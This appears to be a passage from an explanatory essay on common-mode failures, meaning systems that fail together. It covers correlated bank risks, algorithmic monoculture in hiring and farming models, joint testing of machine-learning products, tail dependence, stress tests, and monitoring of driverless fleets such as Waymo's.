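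Competition is another defence against shared failure, but it may be weaker in finance than in hiring. A firm that finds a good applicant others overlooked benefits immediately. Before 2008, a trader with a better model of default could lose money for years while others used the standard one. Goldman Sachs did benefit from seeing the danger early, but this did not protect the banks that still held mortgage securities.

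They argue that a fault is easier to find and remove in a single algorithm than in the combined effects of many. This applies well outside hiring, as Waymo's ability to restrict its whole fleet in a day suggests. They describe their work as theoretical and leave other fields, such as medicine and criminal justice, to later research.

### Banks that diversify into the same risks

Variety between banks can conflict with variety within each bank. When banks spread their money over several kinds of asset, each becomes less likely to fail, but if they all spread it in similar ways, they become more likely to fail together (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011, *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*).

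Suppose there are two kinds of asset with independent losses. In a given year, each has an 8% chance of losing 35% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 60%. A bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its money.

| How two banks invest | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each puts everything in a different asset | 10% | 1% |
| Each puts half in both assets | 4.6% | 4.6% |

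If two banks each divide their money equally among the same assets, each is protected against a moderate loss in one asset, and no other division would make it safer. But the banks then have identical holdings, so they always fail together. The expected number of failures drops by more than half, while the chance that both banks fail rises nearly fivefold.

In this example, diversifying is worth it unless losing both banks at once costs more than five times as much as losing one. Losing two small banks probably wouldn't cost that much, but losing most of a country's banks easily could, because borrowers would have nowhere else to borrow and every bank would be trying to sell the same assets.

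Making individual banks safer may make the financial system more dangerous, according to Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011). Regulators traditionally inspected banks one at a time, and an inspector who did so in this case would approve of both banks dividing their money equally. Haldane and May similarly complain in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that financiers designed the complex securities sold before 2008 to improve returns at single institutions, with almost no attention to their effect on the whole system.

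### What variety costs in accuracy

If one model is better than the rest, variety requires somebody to use a worse one. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, calculated the resulting loss for models that tell Moroccan cereal farmers how much fertilizer to use. These farms resemble a fleet of cars more than a job market, because one farm's mistake does not prevent another from making the same one.

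Belgaid adds together two kinds of loss. One is the average error on each farm. The other is a penalty for errors that many farms make in the same direction, such as all using too much. If every model is equally accurate and their shared errors are unrelated to one another, the total loss is:

L = (r/2) × [1 + λ(ρH + (1 − ρ)/n)]

Here r is a model's typical squared error, ρ is the share of that error common to all the model's users, n is the number of farms, and λ is the weight given to the collective penalty. H measures concentration and equals 1 if everyone uses the same model and 1/3 if three models have equal shares. With many farms, their separate errors cancel out, leaving almost only the shared errors.

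When one model is more accurate, moving a few farms to the second-best model is worthwhile if λ is greater than about (r₂ − r₁)/(2ρr₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the squared errors of the best and second-best models and ρ is the fraction of the error that is shared. For example, if the second model's squared error is 20% larger and a quarter of the error is shared, λ must be above about 0.4.

Belgaid applied a more general version to five crop systems, using the three most accurate models for each and allowing average error to rise by at most 10%. The best mixture reduced the calculated loss by 10.89% to 41.53%, or 19.41% on average. In four of the five systems, between 82% and 92% of farms still used the best model, because the limit on average error restricted use of the others. More variety would have reduced the calculated loss further. Giving the three models equal shares also reduced the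 loss, but it broke the 10% limit for every crop and nearly doubled the average error for one.

These percentages depend on illustrative parameters. Belgaid set ρ at 0.25 and λ at 20 without data to estimate either. A λ of 20 weights shared errors heavily, and with λ at 0 variety only does harm. The models' accuracy was also measured against an existing source of recommendations, not against crop outcomes. The results therefore do not predict that farms would lose 19% less money.

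Belgaid's exact savings are less useful than the finding that they shrink as the models' errors become more correlated. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5, the savings fell to between 1.19% and 15.94%, and at 0.95 or above there was no real benefit. Language models from different suppliers often give the same wrong answers, so a buyer could pay for several and get little protection.

### Can training make failures independent?

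Developers might be able to create variety on purpose. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Their example is someone who applies for a loan at several banks and needs only one to judge the application correctly.

Training usually involves random choices, so repeating it on the same data can give a different model. Cohen and colleagues show that for this repetition to help, the training method must be *pointwise replicable*, which means that if the random choices stay the same, changing the data sample seldom changes the answer to a given case. The data then has little influence on which models are wrong, and new random choices give a fresh chance of being right.

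Let q be the chance that one training run gives a model that is wrong about a particular case, and let ρ now be the chance that a change of sample alters the answer. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the developer has drawn a sample for which:

P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the formula gives at most a 0.24% chance that all five are wrong. But there may be a 10% chance of drawing a bad sample, for which the formula gives no guarantee. With a different trade-off in the theorem, the overall bound, including bad samples, is about 6%. By comparison, a single model would be wrong 10% of the time, and five fully independent models would all be wrong 0.001% of the time. A smaller ρ gives a tighter bound, but the amount of data needed grows at least roughly as 1/ρ².

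An accurate training method meets the requirement that q be below one half in the great majority of cases, but the rare conditions that matter most here may well be among the exceptions.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no training method can generally make up for missing data. Suppose a condition occurs in one case in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of not containing it, and then every model trained on that sample may fail in the same way. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600 cases, and training more models on the original 1,000 doesn't reduce it.

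Even this calculation may be too optimistic for finance or weather, because it assumes each new case is an independent draw. A lender who collects data on a million more mortgages from years of rising house prices still has no example of a nationwide fall.

A simpler method is to divide the data and train each model on a separate part, which makes their errors independent. Cohen and colleagues recommend this method unless there is another reason to want replicability. Each model is less accurate than one trained on all the data. But in an idealised setting where a perfect rule exists and the data contain no mistakes, the guarantee against two models both failing is still better than the standard guarantee for a single model trained on all the data. If the whole dataset lacks a condition, every model is trained without it.

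The measure also suits loan applicants better than road networks or banking systems. An applicant is safe if one of five banks gets the decision right. The ten power lines collapsed when three failed, so a method that only prevents all ten from failing together would not have prevented the collapse.

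## How can a common-mode weakness be detected before it causes a mass failure?

Better training may stop future models from failing together, but operators also need to find the weaknesses their current systems share. They can trace shared parts in a design, test several systems on the same cases, simulate rare conditions, and watch for warning signs in daily use. A design review can begin before the system is built, but it finds only what the reviewers think to look for. Live monitoring requires less foresight but may leave operators only minutes to act.

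### Tracing what the units share

Reviewers start by listing everything each unit needs and marking the items that appear on more than one list. This check can find shared weaknesses like the one exposed by a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to some insulation. The fire damaged cables for several emergency cooling systems because the cables ran close together, although the systems would have looked separate on a diagram of the pumps.

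Nuclear engineers now look for coupling factors, such as a shared room, manufacturer, maintenance crew or written procedure. Aircraft designers check which parts sit close together, which outside events (such as a bird strike or a burst engine) could damage several parts at once, and which design or maintenance mistakes could affect parts that are supposed to be independent. The same approach works for driverless cars and credit ratings.

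| Shared item | Question to ask | Failure in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Software | What does every unit do when it detects a hazard? | Waymo's car in the San Antonio flood |
| Data | Which conditions are missing from the record? | Mortgage ratings before 2008 |
| Sensors | What could block all of them at once? | Air France 447 |
| Power and networks | What happens if every unit loses its connection? | Wuhan, if the reported explanation is right |
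| Staff | How many units can they help in the same minute? | San Francisco blackout |

A review would probably have caught the weakness in San Francisco, because Waymo knew that its cars relied on one kind of remote help and could have estimated how many requests a large blackout would produce. On Air France 447, the three probes obviously met the same air, but a reviewer also had to know that ice crystals could block them, which earlier incidents had shown. Fitch's staff reportedly told a customer that their model would break down if house prices stopped rising, so a weakness can be known and still not be fixed.

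Reviews are less useful when the list of shared parts is long and nearly all of them are harmless. The A320s with L104 also had many other programs in common, so a list of shared software alone would not have singled out L104. Reviewers can narrow the search by assuming that each shared part fails in turn and counting the units that would stop. They also need access to information about what is shared. In August 2007, no hedge fund could see what its rivals owned, so none could have traced the overlap in their holdings.

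### Comparing joint and separate failures

Joint testing needs much less access, because a tester only has to see which cases each system gets wrong. Suppose engineers run two driving programs, A and B, on the same 10,000 recorded scenes.

| | B fails | B works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| A works | 240 | 9,560 | 9,800 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

A fails on 2% of scenes and B on 3%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%, which is six scenes. They both fail on 60, ten times as many. The correlation between their failures is:

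φ = [P(both) − p_A p_B] / √[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

This gives only 0.23, even though B fails on 30% of the scenes where A fails. The 30% figure matters most to an engineer counting on B as a backup.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed measuring how often several systems fail the same people by the ratio of observed to expected joint failures. They used it to test the assumption behind design review, that systems with shared parts fail together more often. They trained models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same records, and others from separate samples of the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, although the models' individual error rates hardly changed.

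Sharing a model had less predictable effects. When detecting earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models that started from CLIP, a large image model, failed together less than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the small celebrity dataset. Listing the parts that systems share can therefore help testers decide where to look, but it doesn't measure the risk.

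*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the comparison to commercial products. It used an audit of systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, with three systems for each task and 11 datasets. The table shows five of the datasets. The column for independent failures is the product of the three systems' separate failure rates.

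| Task (dataset) | Best system fails | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1% | about 260 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Sentiment of other text (SHOP) | 7.8% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 |

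On every dataset, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures was 260 for spoken commands, but this ratio can grow very large when systems are accurate, because the expected number of joint failures is then tiny. The observed rate of 1% is also rounded. A more informative measure is the share of the best system's failures that the other two would have caught. This was about half for spoken commands and ranged from about 40% to 70% across the five tasks. The extra systems help, but much less than a buyer who assumed independence would expect.

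Toups and colleagues also tracked the products from 2020 to 2022. When one product improved, on average only 10% of the improvement came on cases that both other systems got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases where it could have improved. In one year, Amazon's system corrected 303 more errors than it introduced on the WAIMAI dataset, but the number of joint failures stayed the same. It fixed 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, and began to fail on 78 others that the other two already got wrong. This fits Knight and Leveson's suspicion that ordinary testing mostly removes faults found in only one program.

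People can fail together more than machines do. Toups and colleagues compared two models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results overlapped more. Two doctors are too few to represent the profession, but the comparison is useful because the doctors and the models judged the same cases. It also shows that an average can hide dependence. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would have if their failures were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. For the dermatologists, this difference did not vary significantly with skin tone.

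The largest follow-up, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. All the employers used models from pymetrics, which score applicants on how they play a set of online games. Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% received a negative recommendation every time, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have produced figures of about 3% and about 0.02%, though some jobs were more selective than others.

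Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which probably shared little software. The companies' rejections were nearly independent of one another. This is weaker evidence against pymetrics than it seems, because the researchers had made the invented applicants about equally attractive, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ more, and human managers deciding separately would also reject some of them everywhere. The pymetrics models also reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against every application made in that time.

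The hiring study's most useful method for finding weaknesses is to run the same cases through many models. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on the same 939 applicants, and every applicant passed at least 52. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely for plausible jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent. A regulator could similarly run several companies' driving software on the same recorded storm.

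Someone outside the companies probably has to organise such tests, since each company sees only its own failures. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Kathleen Creel, who worked on all three studies, says providers may not know that their systems are failing the same people.

### Hard cases or shared weaknesses?

We cannot tell from a ratio above one why systems fail together. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 driving scenes were recorded in heavy rain.

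| Scenes | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 in ordinary weather | 50 | 110 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 500 in heavy rain | 150 | 190 | 59 | 57 |

Within each kind of weather, the programs fail almost independently. Nearly all of the excess joint failures occur because rain is hard for both programs, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Splitting the table by weather does not make the programs any safer, because both still fail on about 12% of scenes in heavy rain, and most scenes on a wet day have heavy rain.

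Kim and colleagues had used leaderboard answers to show that language models share errors. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made the same adjustment to those answers by estimating how difficult each question was and then checking whether models still agreed more than expected. The excess agreement mostly shrank, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than expected.

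The models may still share weaknesses. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong for the same avoidable reason looks hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement could not be distinguished from noise, and it emerged as they added models from other companies. The same thing happened with 40 models of one type that predicted people's incomes. Dependence is therefore hardest to measure when every system in the test has the same weakness. They also prove that a sufficiently elaborate definition of difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint failures.

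An operator who wants to know how many cars will stop in the rain doesn't need to know why programs A and B fail together. Toups and colleagues say much the same about people whom every system fails. The cause matters when the operator looks for a remedy. If heavy rain defeats any possible program, buying a third won't help, but if A and B both learned from data with little rain in it, a program with different training might. The best way to find out is to add a system of a very different kind. For example, when AI weather models underestimated record heat, the task might have seemed impossible if a physics-based model had not done better.

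The test itself can also cause correlated errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that when one model's answers were drawn independently, there was no detectable pattern in which questions it got right together. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a test run shared a random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one small model. Testers can reduce these effects by changing the seed and rotating the answers.

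When a language model marks the answers in a joint test, it misses the shared errors that the test is meant to find. Kim and colleagues found that a model overrates less accurate models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

A shared error can be detected by comparing answers with a correct one, but not by checking whether they agree. Cohen and colleagues distinguish research on whether models agree from their own question of whether models are wrong together. Before 2008, banks compared their prices for hypothetical CDOs in a monthly exercise that measured only agreement. A bank could learn that its price was unusual, but not that all the prices were wrong.

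Joint tests with the right cases would plausibly have exposed the circle mistake that many coding agents shared. Such tests would have revealed little about mortgage securities if analysts had used only years of rising house prices, when the securities hardly ever failed together.

### Supplying the rare condition

A stress test can supply rare conditions that are missing from past records. Measuring correlation across all days is a poor substitute because most days are calm. Suppose two banks have independent daily returns with a standard deviation of 1% on 99% of days, and each loses 5% in a panic on the remaining 1%. The correlation between their returns over all days is only 0.2, yet they always have their worst days together. If their returns instead followed a joint bell curve with the same correlation, one bank's worst 1% of days would coincide with the other's only about 3% of the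 time. An analyst whose records contained no panic would find no correlation.

Statisticians describe the difference by *tail dependence*:

λ = the limit, as q shrinks to zero, of P(B is in its worst q | A is in its worst q)

The Gaussian copula has a tail dependence (λ) of zero for any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, when one loss is in its worst tenth of outcomes, the other has a 32% chance of being in its own worst tenth. That chance falls to 13% for the worst hundredth and 5% for the worst thousandth. An analyst can raise the correlation to make joint losses more common, but the most extreme losses will still be nearly independent in the model.

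Bank regulators avoid estimating λ by choosing a disaster and calculating what each bank would lose. In 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest banks against a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. In the 2024 scenario, house prices fell by 36% and unemployment reached 10%. Testing banks against a similar scenario before 2008 would plausibly have revealed the danger in mortgage CDOs, provided the regulators did not rely on the agencies' ratings to calculate the losses.

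Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages, regularly passed their regulator's stress test until the government had to take them over in September 2008. The regulator had left the test's model of defaults unchanged for years while lending standards fell. Testing banks separately also leaves out the effect of their selling the same assets. If every bank can survive a 36% fall in prices only by selling assets, prices may fall further than the scenario assumed.

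A test of a driverless fleet has to be large enough to overload whatever the cars share. Suppose again that remote agents can handle 100 requests a minute, and that each car in a blacked-out area sends one every ten minutes. A trial with 900 cars would run smoothly, while one with 1,200 would leave cars waiting in the road. Engineers can simulate the extra cars without putting them on the street, but they need real agents, or good measurements of how fast agents work. They should also cut the traffic lights, the mobile network and the depot's power together, since one blackout can affect all three.

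This kind of simulation is the method most likely to have caught the San Francisco weakness before December 2025. It might also have prevented the accident in San Antonio, where the software detected the water and kept going, because a simulated flood could have shown that response. Hedge funds in 2007 could have tested what would happen if a rival quickly sold the same shares. The Flash Crash would have been harder to anticipate this way, because it arose from programs at many firms and no single firm could have simulated them all accurately.

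Someone still has to choose which disasters to consider. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Its risk assessment covered tsunamis but treated extreme ones as too unlikely to justify a very high seawall. Shortly before the 2011 disaster, the regulator found an error in the seawall calculations, but the operator did not hurry to correct it.

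### What a quiet record can show

Operators may prefer to rely on experience, especially if thousands of units have already come through bad weather. But units that meet the same storm provide much less evidence than their number suggests. If their failures have correlation ρ, the number of independent units that would give as much information about the average failure rate is:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

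If the correlation between car failures in the same storm is ρ = 0.1, 1,000 cars in one storm provide about as much information as ten independent cars. Ten thousand cars would provide about the same amount, because the effective number of independent cars cannot exceed 1/ρ. An operator therefore learns more by sending a few cars through another storm than by sending many more through the same one.

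The evidence about mass failure is thinner still, since each storm either produces one or does not. If the chance per storm is p, the chance of s storms without a mass failure is (1 − p)ˢ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that the record leaves reasonably plausible, the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/s)

| Storms without a mass failure | Upper bound per storm | Years needed at five storms a year |
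|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 4 |
| 59 | 5% | 12 |
| 299 | 1% | 60 |

If a fleet's cars can only fail together, the chance of a mass failure in the next storm could still be nearly 14% after 20 storms without a failure. An analyst who treated 1,000 cars in each of those storms as 20,000 independent trials would wrongly put the upper bound on a car's chance of failure at 0.015%, more than 900 times too low.

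Even 60 years of storms would not be conclusive, because the calculation assumes that the storms are alike and the system stays the same. A company that updates its software every few weeks cannot rely fully on an older version's success in past storms. Stress tests and design reviews can add evidence, but a record of 20 storms would still fall short of the 299 that the calculation requires.

### Why pooled mileage misleads

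A mileage total also doesn't show where a fleet drove. A company could meet a target for accidents per mile by making its cars safer on the roads they use most and neglecting rare conditions. Its safety claim might then become false as soon as the mix of conditions changed.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, demonstrates this with an invented fleet and five operating conditions. Popov, who works at City, University of London, starts with an estimated accident rate for each condition and an estimate of how much driving takes place in it. The overall rate is the sum over conditions:

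overall rate = Σ (share of miles in a condition × accident rate in that condition)

Five cars then drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The table shows how this changes the estimates. The accident rates are far higher than those of real cars, which makes the effect easier to see.

| Condition | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | After | Share of miles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
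| 1 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 10% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 10% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 30% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Overall | 2.3 | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Every condition now looks safer, but the estimated overall rate has risen by about 7% because the cars did a larger share of their driving in condition 1, the most dangerous, than expected. Pooling all the miles would instead lower the estimate to about 2.0, because it would count the 500 accident-free miles without regard to the conditions in which they were driven.

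Whether the pessimistic answer is right depends on why the cars were in condition 1. The new mix is a reasonable forecast if passengers wanted to go there. If engineers sent the cars there for testing, the mix is a poor guide to future journeys, and the original shares would give an overall rate of about 1.95. Popov's calculation assumes that the miles are a sample of future use, so a company that deliberately tested in bad weather would have to exclude those miles from its estimate of the mix.

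Sorting Waymo's miles by condition before the floods would have shown engineers that they had almost no data from deep water and needed to test there. Millions of dry miles could not replace that data. Sorting the miles would not have measured the risk of a mass failure, however. Popov assumes that accidents on different miles are independent once we know the condition, so 1,000 cars that each drive a mile in the same storm count as 1,000 separate trials, when a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes would make them equivalent to about ten.

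### Watching the system in use

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in the number of cars sending requests about dead traffic lights. Suppose the cars normally send two of these requests a minute, independently of one another. An alert that sounds at ten requests in a minute would go off by chance about once every two weeks. Raising the threshold to 12 would cut false alarms to about one every 17 months, and a surge of 100 requests a minute would still trigger the alert within seconds. In practice, false alarms would be more common, because even a small outage produces a cluster of requests.

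On the day of the blackout, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests to its staff began to surge, so an alert based on that surge could have brought the suspension forward by at most 55 minutes. An alert that counted dark traffic lights could have given up to five hours' warning, because it would have measured the outage itself rather than the strain on staff. But it would also have sounded during outages that the fleet could handle, so operators might have learned to ignore it.

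Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests to remote staff. This reduces the staff's workload but removes some human checks. If the software misjudged junctions with unlit signals in certain conditions, perhaps at night or in rain, marking a third of a city could allow hundreds of cars to repeat the mistake. Marking would be safer if staff still checked a small sample of crossings.

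In his paper on dynamic assessment, Popov proposes that each car monitor its own risk. The car would predict this risk from how much it drives in each condition and the whole fleet's accident rates in those conditions. If the predicted risk rose above what the safety claim allowed, the operator would stop the car or warn its user. A company could then recall only the cars used in dangerous conditions. Popov contrasts this with the periodic reviews common in other industries, which may be a year or more apart. He tested the method only on invented data, because the accident databases he examined lacked the necessary detail. The method also cannot estimate the danger of a condition that no car in the fleet has encountered.

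For those conditions, a car needs a monitor that detects when the car has left its operational design domain and moves it to a safe state. Popov notes that both steps can fail. Waymo's car in San Antonio failed to move to a safe state, and in the crashes that NHTSA is investigating, Tesla's software often failed to detect that the car had left its domain.

Road weather sensors, which the NTSB recommended after the Fort Worth crash, might have detected the ice that the maintenance crew missed.

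Companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few units first and watching them. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers almost as soon as it arrived, so a trial on 1% of them would have exposed the fault within minutes. A staged release is much less useful against a weakness that appears only under rare conditions. If Airbus had first installed L104 on 60 of its 6,000 aircraft, the trial would have had roughly one hundredth of the fleet's chance of encountering the conditions that upset the JetBlue flight.

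A monitor can also cause a mass failure while working as intended on every unit, as happened in Wuhan if the reported explanation is correct. An operator therefore has to track how many cars are stopping at once as well as whether each one stops.
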